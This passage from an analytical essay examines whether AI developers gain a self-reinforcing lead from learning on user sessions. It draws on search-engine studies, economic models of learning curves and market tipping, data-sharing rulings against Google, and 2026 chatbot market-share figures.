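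Having more data on each user also seems to help. In *Data Network Effects* (2019), Schaefer and Sapi studied about 80 million Yahoo searches by 29 million users over 32 days in the summer of 2010. They counted a result as good if the user's last click was on the top link, since someone who clicks it and comes back to try another probably didn't find what they wanted. Quality improved as more people searched for a keyword, and it improved faster when Yahoo already had more data on those people. Their explanation is that a click is more informative when the search engine knows something about the person who made it, because it can then offer the same link to similar people. In the published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they warn that ignoring this effect could lead researchers to underestimate the advantages of scale.

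If the same is true of AI models, per-customer learning and pooled learning would reinforce each other. A developer whose assistant had worked for the importer for a year would be better at understanding the bookkeeper's corrections and judging which other firms they applied to. But the evidence from search is mixed. Schaefer and Sapi cite an earlier study by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, which found no sign that search results got worse when search engines kept users' data for less time.

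The cleanest experiment took place at Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues had Cliqz answer 5,000 queries in April 2020 using the same algorithm but 12 different amounts of its own click data, from 0.1% to 100%. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing where the results came from.

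For the most popular 5% of queries, the quality of Cliqz's results rose until it was using about a fifth of its data, then levelled off close to Google's. People typed each of the other 95% only about once a week, but together these rarer queries made up 74% of searches. Cliqz's results for them were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

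The method probably makes the curve for rare queries too steep near the top. To imitate a smaller search engine, Cliqz multiplied the number of past clicks on each link by the chosen percentage and rounded down. A link with one past click therefore disappeared at any level below 100%, whereas a real search engine with half the data would have kept about half of such links. Klein and colleagues point to biases in the other direction. For example, Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data, and retraining it would probably have made the results worse. They also accept that their experiment can't show whether more data would have brought Cliqz level with Google.

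Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated what Bing, a much larger search engine than Cliqz, would gain from Google's data. For a year, they followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing. The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. Their estimates imply that each doubling added about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, over the range from one search to 10,000. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. This is a small improvement, even though Bing also gets many rare queries. More than 38% of its searches were for queries made fewer than 100 times in a year.

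Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment to find out how much users care about quality. They recruited 2,354 people and paid some of the Google users among them to try Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These users rated the results as less relevant. Bing's share among them fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance, though the true fall could have been as large as nine points. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to switch, 33% chose to stay with Bing afterwards, and most of those said it was better than they had expected. When the researchers simulated giving Bing all of Google's click data, Google's market share stayed at 88.9%.

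Allcott and colleagues consider their estimates of returns to data more speculative than the rest of their study. They had to extrapolate from new queries to established ones. Their main calculation also leaves out any improvement in Bing's results for one query that comes from data on other queries, although a version that included this gave similar results. Their figures are also close to the earlier ones. For the increase from 300 to 1,900 searches, they estimate a gain of 1.5 percentage points, compared with the gain of about two that He and colleagues found.

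Klein and colleagues, who studied Cliqz, favour making Google share its data, while Allcott and colleagues, who studied Bing, find that sharing would change little. The most likely explanation for the difference is that extra data helps a search engine less when it already has a lot. Cliqz was tiny and had almost no data on most of what people asked, while Bing already had a great deal, and Klein's raters placed Bing's results between those of Google and Cliqz. If AI models learn like search engines, data from use would separate a start-up from the leading developers much more than it would separate the leading developers from each other.

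### What language models have gained from user feedback

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain at the Chinese company Tencent, whose coding assistant suggests code at the programmer's cursor. The method waits until the programmer has moved on, takes the code now at that spot, whether or not the programmer accepted the suggestion, and has another model trim it to a sensible length. Tencent then trains the assistant to suggest that code in the same situation. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside Tencent it rose from 25% to 37.6%, so lessons from one group of programmers helped others, as pooled learning requires.

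The monthly gains came from better ways of extracting, filtering and mixing the examples, not from more use, so they support the second premise less strongly than they seem to. Dong and colleagues used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for their main training. Tencent's assistant had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each a day, so 50,000 examples is less than 2% of one day's requests. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would receive that many requests in two days, although it would have to discard some of them.

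Dong and colleagues tested the effect of more data separately. They trained on between 30,000 and 200,000 examples in the programming language Python and measured how closely the model's code matched a reference answer. Apart from a few outliers, the score kept rising without a plateau. They conclude that a widely used product gives its owner a "strategic moat", because it exposes the model to rare, unpublished kinds of work that competitors never see. But 200,000 examples is less than a tenth of one day's requests at Tencent, so the test covers only the beginning of the curve, where almost any theory would predict good returns.

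General chatbots can learn from ordinary conversation too. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a version of self-distillation in which the copy of the model acting as teacher also sees the user's next message. Training this way on real conversations from the WildChat dataset improved a model's scores on standard tests of instruction following without harming its other abilities. Anyone can download WildChat, so even developers with no users can get this gain.

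Returns to data are hard to measure by comparing a product's successive versions, because developers change many things at once. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes seven versions of a chat model built between January and July 2024. In human ratings against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model's win rate rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. But all seven versions came before the full launch, and the team selected them mainly with tests that didn't involve users. Small trials on users suggested that the early versions were increasingly engaging, though some of those results could have been due to chance.

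More use can also make a model worse. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small language models that did 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. It covered 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. In other runs, a separate model judged each attempt from the user's reaction. One version of this judge counted polite thanks as approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. In a set of customer-service tasks where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked, 80% of the attempts that the judge accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

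Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, a model's final performance depended more closely on the share of failures among its lessons than on the number of lessons. The number still mattered, though. Kongsilp's best judge let through few failures but also few lessons, and its models stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, then declined over the following month and a half. These were tiny models, each learning alone from an artificial user, and a leading developer would filter its data much better. But filtering is hardest in work that customers can't check themselves, such as tax advice, where extra use may add errors as well as lessons.

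### How far the evidence from search applies to whole jobs

As with search engines, AI models that do whole jobs will probably improve quickly on common cases and much more slowly on rare ones, and each doubling of use will probably bring a limited improvement. The size of these gains is much less certain.

Small error rates add up when a job has many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model has a 5% chance of error at each, and any error ruins the result. The model will succeed 36% of the time. Under the earlier power law, ten times as much data would cut the error rate per step to just under 4%, raising the success rate to 44%. For a customer, that's a bigger difference than 1.3 percentage points in the click-through rate. The calculation somewhat overstates the effect of errors, because agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes.

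Customers for AI models may also respond more to quality than search users do. People use search engines for free, and if the top link is wrong they try the next. A firm that pays to have its accounts prepared, and might owe a penalty if they are wrong, has much more reason to compare suppliers. The indifference Allcott and colleagues found among search users is therefore a poor guide to how businesses would choose between AI models.

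Language models also generalise more than search engines do. Learning about one query seems to help Bing little with others, but a model that learns the freight rule from an importer may also handle insurance and import duties better. This makes each session more valuable, but it doesn't necessarily favour the leader, because a rival could work out the same general rule from fewer examples and so sooner reach the point where more use adds little.

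A search engine records within seconds whether the user clicked, while feedback on the importer's accounts is slow and scarce. A model could therefore learn much less from an accounting session than from a search session, even though the accounting session contains far more information.

### Diminishing returns and the need for practice

In December 2025, Patel wrote that the first thousand AI agents deployed as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand would each learn less. He doubted that the millionth agent would see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guessed that improvement might follow a power law in the number of deployed agents. With the exponent from the earlier example, a second thousand agents would cut the error rate by 7%, but going from 999,000 agents to a million would cut it by 0.01%.

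Patel's guess depends on how varied the work is, and nobody has measured that for consulting or for most other jobs. Cliqz's results are a reason for caution. Most searches were for things that hardly anyone asked, though people might also have guessed that a search engine would soon have seen nearly everything its users wanted to know.

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that models stand to gain a lot from deployment because they have no other way to practise most jobs. The essay disputes the idea that AI systems could become superhuman at everything while confined to a data centre. Reed argues that models, like people, become good at what they practise. Programming is unusual because the work consists of text, and the internet contains a huge amount of it. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing the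 work step by step. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no public archive shows how founders negotiate a round of investment. He compares training a model on what people have written about such work to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Reed considers two ways around this. Better algorithms might need fewer examples, but he replies that they won't help if no relevant examples exist. Developers could simulate the work, but they can't tell whether a simulation teaches the right skill unless they can compare it with real results. Even in programming, he reports, maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. He also argues that some of the necessary information doesn't exist until someone acts. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for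 a new product until a firm offers it to them, so no simulation can contain the answer.

Reed calls part of his argument a guess, and relies more on examples than measurements. Developers can also give a model practice without customers. Patel quotes Beren Millidge's observation that they pay doctors, scientists and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers. A developer that wanted an AI bookkeeper could hire bookkeepers to do sample accounts with it. This is slow and expensive, but it works to some extent, and Composer's largest jump in ability came from simulated sessions. Reed's argument is strongest for work where success depends on how other people react, such as sales or negotiation, and weaker for accounts, where an expert can check the answer.

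Practice can be essential and still bring diminishing returns. A surgeon can't learn to remove an appendix without operating on people, but her two-thousandth operation teaches her much less than her second. If AI models are similar, a developer with no agents in a field would be at a serious disadvantage there, while two developers with several thousand agents each might be nearly equal. Being first into each new field would then matter more than a lead in total use, though the advantage of being first would last only until a rival had enough practice. Reed thinks that, for this reason, developers may well take over lines of business one at a time.

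Patel's example of the consultants also assumes that the work stays the same, and it might not. A model that has mastered routine consulting will get harder assignments, each with its own learning curve, and experience helps most at the start of each curve. Customers would give those assignments to whichever model could already attempt them, so the leading developer would usually be the first to learn from them.

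## When a lead in users feeds itself

Whether a lead in users will grow depends on how customers respond to differences in quality, as well as on diminishing returns to data. If nearly all customers would move to a model that made 1% fewer mistakes, a tiny gain from extra use could win the whole market, but even a large gain might change little if hardly any of them noticed. Economists say a market is tipping when it moves towards one dominant firm because that firm's lead helps it gain more customers. The third premise of the argument is in effect a prediction that markets for AI will tip.

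### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple invented example helps locate the threshold. Two developers compete for users. The quality of each developer's model is a·ln(D), where D is the amount of use it has learned from so far, ln is the natural logarithm, and a is the returns to data. Each doubling of use therefore adds the same amount to quality. Users choose between the developers in the ratio exp(b × the gap in quality), where b is how strongly users respond to quality. Together, these formulas imply that new use splits between the developers in the ratio (D1/D2)^k, where D1 and D2 are the two developers' values of D and k = ab.

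Suppose the leader has two million sessions and its rival has one million, and new sessions split in proportion to each developer's past sessions raised to the power k. If k is 0.5, new sessions split 1.41 to 1, so the leader's relative lead shrinks. If k is 1.5, they split 2.83 to 1, and its relative lead grows. After total use has doubled three times, with the split recalculated at each doubling, the leader has 1.33 times its rival's use if k is 0.5 and 3.7 times if k is 1.5. The relative lead grows only if k is above 1, which means that twice as much data must improve a model enough for users to choose it by more than two to one.

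That condition is hard to meet. Under the earlier power law, in which the error rate falls as D^(−0.1), a developer with ten times its rival's use gets 7.9% of invoices wrong when the rival gets 10% wrong. To keep its lead from shrinking, it would have to win ten new customers for every one who chose the rival. If the error rate fell as D^(−0.5), the leader would get only 3.2% wrong, and winning new customers at ten to one would be more plausible. In web search, k seems to be far below one, given how little Allcott and colleagues expected Bing to gain from Google's click data.

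Anything that raises returns to data raises k. Returns are higher when a developer can turn more of each session into lasting improvement, when one customer's lessons help others, and when many rare cases remain to be learned. k also rises when customers respond more strongly to quality, as they might if mistakes cost them money, if they can measure the difference, or if rival products are otherwise similar. Software that picks a model for each task, such as Cursor's Auto setting, could respond to differences a person would never notice. Switching costs lower k and so make a market slower to tip. For example, a furniture importer won't leave for a slightly better shared model if it would lose a year of per-customer learning.

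Even when k is below the threshold of one, learning from use can magnify a lead that comes from something else. Suppose one developer would win users by two to one with equal data, because its assistant comes installed on phones. If R is the ratio of its total use to its rival's, its lead settles where R = 2 × R^k. The lead grows to 4 to 1 if k is 0.5, and to 16 to 1 if k is 0.75.

The illustration leaves out prices, and quality never reaches a limit. Economists who have modelled competition between firms that learn reach different conclusions largely because they treat prices and limits on quality differently.

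### Whether there is always more to learn

The economic idea of a learning curve comes from manufacturing, where a firm's costs tend to fall as it gains experience. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that make somewhat different products and set prices for a series of buyers whose tastes they can't fully predict. Each sale lowers the seller's later costs, so it is worth more than the money it brings in, and both firms may cut prices to get it.

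Cabral and Riordan found conditions under which dominance reinforces itself, so that a firm with a lead becomes more likely to extend it. They also constructed examples in which this doesn't happen, even though a firm finishes learning after just two sales. Where dominance reinforces itself strongly, society benefits from the learning curve, but the firms would be better off without it because they give away the gains in competing for customers. When the model includes fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market, a firm may cut its prices partly to drive the other out.

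The leader's advantage doesn't last forever in this model, as Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) explain in *Competing with Big Data*. Once the leader's costs reach their minimum, further sales no longer lower them, while the other firm keeps learning from its own sales and reducing its costs. Eventually both have the same costs and share the market equally. The smaller firm survives that long because some buyers always strongly prefer its product. If a large enough cost disadvantage could reduce its sales to zero, the market could tip permanently.

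Prüfer and Schottmüller's own model has no such ceiling. It describes services, such as search engines, that are free to use and earn money in proportion to their number of users. Two firms take turns investing in quality. Improving quality by an amount x costs γx²/2 + αx(1 − D), where D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how useful data from users is. If α is 0.5, the first small improvement costs 0.1 per unit of quality for a firm with 80% of users and 0.4 for a firm with 20%. The larger firm can therefore make the same improvement at a lower cost, however good both products already are.

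They prove that, from almost any starting point, one firm eventually dominates. A quality gap of 1 gives the better firm every user, so both firms have users only when the gap is between −1 and 1, a range of 2. The starting gaps that keep the market competitive for T periods span less than 2/(1 + α/(2γ))^(T/2) of this range. With α and γ both at 0.5, that span is less than 0.035 after 20 periods. If data matter only a tenth as much, with α at 0.05, the upper limit is 1.2 after 20 periods and still 0.17 after 100. A market in which data help only a little will still tip in this model, but it might take so long that a new technology arrives first.

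Tipping also weakens innovation. The smaller firm knows that the leader could match any improvement at lower cost, so it stops investing. The leader then has little reason to invest either, and in some cases it also stops and collects monopoly profits. It can do this safely because its data would let it push out any firm that tried to return. Patel predicts that the returns to being ahead will accelerate, but in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model the leader stays ahead for good while its product may hardly improve.

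They also consider connected markets, in which data from one service improve another. A firm that dominates one market can use its data to enter another and come to dominate that too. An AI developer whose model had learned from programmers might do the same in the market for accounting tools, if what the model had learned also helped with accounting.

Whether AI quality has an upper limit depends on how broadly the market is defined. An assistant that classifies invoices can't do better than getting them all right, and once the leader is close to that, its rivals can catch up. Prüfer and Schottmüller accept that tipping would give way to catching up if quality had an upper limit. For AI work as a whole, any limit is much further away, so individual markets might become more equal over time while the same developer keeps reaching new markets first.

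### Paying customers to teach the model

If a product improves with use, a firm that is behind can increase use by charging less. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models this with two firms that learn from their customers. Each product has a basic value, plus an amount that depends on how many periods the firm has served the market. The firms set prices in every period and can charge below cost. Customers are all alike, so the firm with the better offer serves all of them.

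An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Suppose an incumbent's assistant has learned everything it can from use, which makes it worth an extra $100 a year to each customer. A newcomer's assistant has learned nothing yet, but each year it serves the market adds $20 to its annual value per customer, until it reaches the same $100 after five years. The newcomer also has a better underlying model, worth an extra $30 a year to each customer. The two assistants cost the same to run, and both firms value a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

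At first the newcomer's product is worth $70 less than the incumbent's. To win customers, the newcomer has to charge $70 below cost in the first year, then $50, $30 and $10 below cost in the next three. It makes a small profit in the fifth year and $30 per customer in every year after that. Since the later profits are worth more than the early losses, the newcomer takes the market from the start. With these numbers, it can do so whenever its underlying model is worth at least $26 more than the incumbent's. If both products had to be free, as they are in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the newcomer couldn't offer a discount, so it would need an advantage of $100.

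In an earlier version of the paper, Hagiu and Wright (2020) prove that the firm that would create the most value over time wins, and that a firm that wins once keeps winning. A firm with less data can still win if it learns faster or has more left to learn. But customers don't benefit much from the winner's progress, because the winner only has to match what its rival could offer, and the rival offers less as it falls further behind.

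The model also assumes that the newcomer can finance years of losses and that both firms know exactly how their products will improve. All customers in the model make the same choice, so one firm always serves the whole market. The model can therefore explain which firm wins, but not whether a market with varied customers would have a single winner. Subsidies of this kind seem plausible for AI. Patel expects developers to subsidise users who let them train AI models on their sessions, especially for difficult and valuable work, much as Google gives away search.

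### When customers have to guess what others will choose

Hagiu and Wright compare learning across users (pooled learning) with learning within one user (per-customer learning). Given the same learning curves and starting points, the same firm wins in both cases, but it earns more when learning is pooled. With per-customer learning, a customer who knows that an assistant will become hard to leave asks for a lower price at the start. With pooled learning, one customer's choice doesn't affect what the firms can offer next year, so customers have no such reason to bargain.

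The result changes when an assistant both learns each customer's habits and improves a shared model with what it learns from all of them. Suppose the furniture importer expects to stay with one assistant for years because the assistant will learn its habits. The importer then also cares which developer other firms will choose, because what the assistant learns from them will improve the shared model the importer has committed to. If everyone expects the incumbent to stay on top, everyone has a reason to pick it, even when a newcomer would serve them better. This can happen even when the products are free and anyone may leave at any time.

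Customers' expectations also matter when a product improves while they are using it. A programmer who buys a year's subscription to a frequently updated model like Cursor's Composer benefits from everyone who uses it during that year. If those expectations favour the incumbent, it wins too often in this version of the economic model. The bias is usually largest when the newcomer has the most left to learn.

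This is the strongest theoretical support for the third premise, since AI models may well learn in both ways at once. In *Data-enabled learning* (2021), Hagiu and Wright are more cautious about how much it matters in practice. They argue that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network, and less likely to lock customers in.

Better learning methods could help either the leader or the follower. Hagiu and Wright examine S-shaped curves, in which a product starts improving only after a firm has gathered a minimum amount of data, then improves steadily up to a ceiling. If neither firm has reached the minimum, a method that needs less data helps the leader, because its head start begins to improve its product sooner. If both products are already improving, a method that lets them reach the ceiling sooner helps the follower, because the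 leader's advantage doesn't last as long. A breakthrough in continual learning might therefore favour today's largest developers at first and their rivals later.

### Why rivals might refuse to share what they learn

If exclusive data create the leader's advantage, sharing the data would remove it. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, study when firms would agree to share. In their model, two identical firms run machines, such as warehouse robots, over two periods. In the first period, the machines produce both output and data. In the second, the machines are more productive the more data they have learned from. Each firm learns either from only its own machines or, if the firms share data, from both firms' machines.

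When the price of the output is fixed, sharing data makes the firms better off in total. With the same number of machines, each firm learns from twice as much experience, and its rival's higher output doesn't lower the price it gets. The firms still deploy too few machines in the first period, because each ignores how its data benefits the other. In this case, Tong and Manea recommend that governments encourage sharing and subsidise early deployment.

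This conclusion may not hold when the price depends on the two firms' total output. Suppose each firm has ten machines, and each machine makes one unit if it learns alone or 1.5 units if it learns from shared data. Sharing then raises total output from 20 units to 30. If the price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for each unit sold, total revenue rises from $1,600 to $2,100, and both firms gain. If the price falls by $2.20 for each unit, revenue drops from $1,120 to $1,020, and both firms would rather not share their data.

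If the number of machines is fixed, firms will generally share when the extra output raises the industry's total revenue. This happens when demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% cut in price raises sales by more than 1%. Demand for AI work may be elastic now, while new uses keep appearing, but it may become less elastic in fields where customers need only a certain amount. For example, a firm needs to prepare its tax return only once a year, however cheap that becomes.

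The same reasoning applies to customers who compete with each other. If an AI developer used the importer's corrections to improve a shared model, other importers could cut their costs and prices too. The importer might therefore refuse to let the developer train on its sessions, even if the training would improve every importer's assistant. If many customers refused, pooled learning would slow, and so would the feedback that the third premise relies on.

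### Which assumptions fit AI developers

| Model | Prices | What customers expect | Learning curve | What happens to a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabral and Riordan | Firms set them for each buyer | Buyers don't need to predict what others will do | Costs fall to a minimum | It can grow for a while, but fades if the rival keeps selling |
| Prüfer and Schottmüller | Free to users | Users pick the best product now | No ceiling on quality | It nearly always ends in lasting dominance |
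| Hagiu and Wright | Firms set them, below cost if necessary | Beliefs about others matter in some versions | Many shapes, with or without a ceiling | It lasts unless a rival can create more value over time |
| Tong and Manea | Fixed, or dependent on total output | Plays no part | Flattens towards a ceiling | The firms are identical, so nobody leads |

Free chatbots resemble the services in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, since a rival can't undercut a price of zero, although it could offer more generous usage limits. Paid services for businesses are closer to Hagiu and Wright's model, because rivals can offer discounts and a company choosing an assistant for several years has good reason to consider which developer will keep improving. The third premise is therefore more plausible for consumers who use whatever is free and familiar than for businesses that compare offers, unless per-customer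 learning makes those businesses worry about choosing a developer that stops improving.

None of the four models includes another source of the same lessons for the follower. Prüfer and Schottmüller point out that a firm can hire its rival's engineers without getting its data on users. With AI, a follower can also learn from simulated work, paid experts or a leader's outputs. These substitutes reduce k by making quality depend less on how much a developer's own product is used. A lead in users can feed itself only if the substitutes are poor.

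### Making the leader share its data

Prüfer and Schottmüller recommend requiring firms in data-driven markets to share anonymised data on their users. If competing firms have the same data, the larger one can no longer improve its product more cheaply, which removes the cause of tipping. In their model, mandatory sharing doesn't reduce the dominant firm's incentive to innovate. The overall effect on welfare is ambiguous, but they expect a benefit when data lower the cost of quality enough.

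Courts and regulators are now trying to make Google share data with its competitors. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, but he let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying other companies to make Google their default search engine.

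Both sides appealed. In July 2026, antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google replied in October that it won by competing on merit (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google has also complained to the trial court that the measures enforcers now propose go beyond Mehta's order.

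The European Union has gone into more detail. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must share search data under the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that hardly anyone bought the dataset Google had offered until then. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months, and the data were 4.5 months old on average when a buyer received them. The new order requires daily records and more precise locations, gives rivals access for five years, and bases the price on Google's costs. AI chatbots with search functions can also qualify for the data. In September, Google challenged the order on privacy grounds and asked the court to suspend it (*Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, The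 News International, 2026).

The dispute over rare queries matters because data on those queries would help a small search engine most, as the experiment at Cliqz suggested. A rule that excludes any query typed by fewer than 30 people removes most of what a rival needs. The problem would be worse with AI sessions, because no two importers describe a freight dispute in the same words, and the details that make a session instructive, such as prices and suppliers' names, may also identify the customer. A regulator could instead require developers to share what they learned from sessions, for example as anonymised tasks with correct answers, but someone would have to write and check the tasks.

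Sharing can also weaken a newcomer's reason to compete for customers now. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a newcomer that expects to receive the incumbent's data doesn't need to sell below cost to gain experience. In the earlier example, the newcomer's underlying model is better by $30 a year. Suppose the incumbent's underlying model is worth exactly what it costs to run. Without a mandate, the newcomer's discounts give each customer $100 a year of value above the price, starting in the first year. If the law gives the newcomer the incumbent's data after one year, it waits for the data instead of discounting, and each customer gets $30 of value above the price in the first year and $100 a year after that. The mandate therefore costs each customer $70 in the first year.

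A weaker newcomer, whose underlying model is better by only $10, can't afford to buy its way in. The incumbent keeps the market and leaves customers with $10 a year. With a sharing mandate, customers would get $10 in the first year and $100 in every later year. In this example, a mandate does a little harm when the newcomer could have won without it and a great deal of good when it couldn't. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest when a leader is too far ahead for anyone to challenge it, which is hard for a regulator to judge early on.

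Tong and Manea find a similar effect on deployment. Sharing data makes each firm's machines more productive, which is a reason to deploy more of them. But if its machines have already learned most of what they can from a rival's data, a firm gains little by collecting its own. In their simulations, sharing slightly reduced early deployment where demand was elastic or the market was maturing. Sharing increased early deployment where extra output made prices collapse, but firms wouldn't have chosen to share in that case. They conclude that blanket data-sharing mandates are "misplaced", because the effects depend on demand and on how long learning continues.

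None of these models includes harm from deploying a product too early. In them, slower deployment only means lost output, learning or discounts. For AI, a rule that made early use less valuable to developers could also give them more time to test their AI systems before release.

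## Which firms have the users, and how rivals could keep up without them

ChatGPT has been the most popular AI chatbot since OpenAI released it in November 2022, but in 2026 it lost market share even as it gained users. If a lead in users helped a developer win more users, ChatGPT should by now be pulling away from its rivals. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that ChatGPT grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February to about 1.2 billion. Meanwhile, its share of the market for AI assistant apps fell below half for the first time, to 46.4% in May. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users early in the year, but competition slowed its growth, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

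ChatGPT's lead over Anthropic's Claude in web visits fell from more than 30 to 1 in late 2025 to at most about 5 to 1 by October 2026. In late 2025 ChatGPT received at least two-thirds of visits to AI chatbots, and Claude received under 2%. By October 2026 Claude had 11.7% and Google's Gemini about 25%, which leaves at most 63% for ChatGPT. If the market had been tipping towards ChatGPT, its lead would have grown.

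### Who has which users

OpenAI reports weekly users, Google and Meta report monthly users, and Anthropic publishes no total. OpenAI's figure may count some people twice because they have several accounts or devices, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives estimates that the analytics firm Sensor Tower made with one method for every app. In May 2026, ChatGPT had an estimated 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Google's own figure for Gemini that month was 900 million.

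| Developer | Users | Typical work | Training on users' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week | Mostly personal questions, advice and writing, plus programming | Consumers: yes, unless they opt out. Businesses: no, unless they opt in |
| Google | Over 1 billion a month | General questions, often from Android phones, Gmail or Search | Consumers: yes, unless they opt out. Paying businesses: no |
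| Meta | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | Casual chat inside WhatsApp and Instagram | Consumers: yes |
| Anthropic | About 245 million a month (estimate, May 2026) | A large share of programming | Consumers: yes, if they allow it. Businesses: no |
| Microsoft | 15 million paid seats for its office assistant (January 2026) | Documents, email, spreadsheets | Businesses: no |
| ByteDance | Over 100 million a day (late 2025) | General questions and chat, mostly in China | Consumers: yes, unless they opt out |
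| Cursor | Tab model runs over 400 million times a day | Programming | Yes, unless the user turns on privacy mode |

Having the most users hasn't given a developer the best model. Meta AI had a billion monthly users in May 2025, more than a year before ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, yet Meta's models trailed those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta had put its assistant into apps that billions of people already used, so the figure reflects the reach of those apps more than how much work people gave the assistant.

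In some products, the firm with the users didn't make the model. Microsoft's Copilot runs mainly on OpenAI's models and, since September 2025, partly on Anthropic's. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so other companies run the models on their own machines and the developers never see those sessions. When Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the programmers' reactions went to Cursor rather than Moonshot.

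Anthropic has fewer users than OpenAI or Google, but many of them pay a lot. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 customers each spend more than $100,000. People who use Claude's enterprise version for work other than programming average under $75 a month, which suggests Claude does a limited amount of work for most of them. Anthropic probably has a large advantage in difficult programming sessions and a much smaller one in difficult accounting or law sessions.

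### Which sessions a developer may use

A developer can learn only from sessions it has the right to use. Suppose the furniture importer's bookkeeper pastes a freight invoice into ChatGPT on her personal account. OpenAI is allowed to train on the conversation unless she has turned that off in her settings. If she pastes the same invoice into her firm's business account, OpenAI could learn just as much about freight from it, but can't train on it unless the firm has agreed.

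Most large developers train on consumers' data by default, but not on businesses' data. Companies have trade secrets to protect and lawyers to negotiate for them, and many wouldn't buy a service that trained on their files. Consumers mostly accept the default setting. Google makes a similar distinction among programmers who build on Gemini. It may use their data to improve its products if they use the free tier, but not if they pay.

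Anthropic used to be an exception because it didn't train on consumers' chats unless they sent feedback or its safety systems flagged a conversation. In August 2025 it asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training, with the switch set to "on" by default. If users agree, Anthropic keeps their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change applied to new chats and to old ones that users reopened. It didn't apply to business, government or education customers, or to companies that build products on Claude.

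The change was more valuable to Anthropic than the word "consumer" implies, because it covered the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, on personal plans. Many professional programmers use Claude Code this way. Anthropic therefore gained access to long, difficult sessions in the one field where tests and error messages supply plenty of feedback. It gained much less in accounting, where similar sessions usually take place on company plans.

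A developer can still learn what its customers find difficult when a contract forbids training on their sessions. If fifty importers complain to Anthropic's support staff that Claude mishandles freight, Anthropic can pay an accountant to write a few hundred freight invoices and train on those. This is slower than learning from the sessions, and it misses problems that nobody reports. Patel thinks developers may try to get the sessions by withholding their best models from businesses that refuse to share.

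### Why a billion chats may teach less than a million tasks

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that 73% of consumer messages were unrelated to work and 4.2% were about programming. Anthropic put the share of programming on Claude's consumer service at 36% in the same year. These shares don't show which developer had more programming sessions. If ChatGPT's users sent ten times as many messages as Claude's, they would have sent slightly more about programming.

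How much a developer can learn from each session may matter more than how many sessions it has. Someone who asks for a soup recipe rarely reports how the soup turned out. A programmer who spends a day with a coding agent rejects some of its edits, runs the tests and keeps what works. Suppose that one in 1,000 casual chats contains a correction that would improve a model's office work, and that one in five sessions of professional work does. A developer with a billion casual chats would then get a million useful corrections, the same number as a rival with five million professional sessions, despite having 200 times as many sessions.

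Casual chats are useful because they cover every subject and language and show developers what ordinary people misunderstand. They also teach a model to be a pleasant companion, which is valuable if companionship is the product. But for the whole jobs that Patel has in mind, the best sessions mostly belong to businesses that haven't agreed to let developers train on them. This weakens the third premise for now, because the developers with the most users can't learn from much of the work that would help them most.

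### How the lead has changed since 2023

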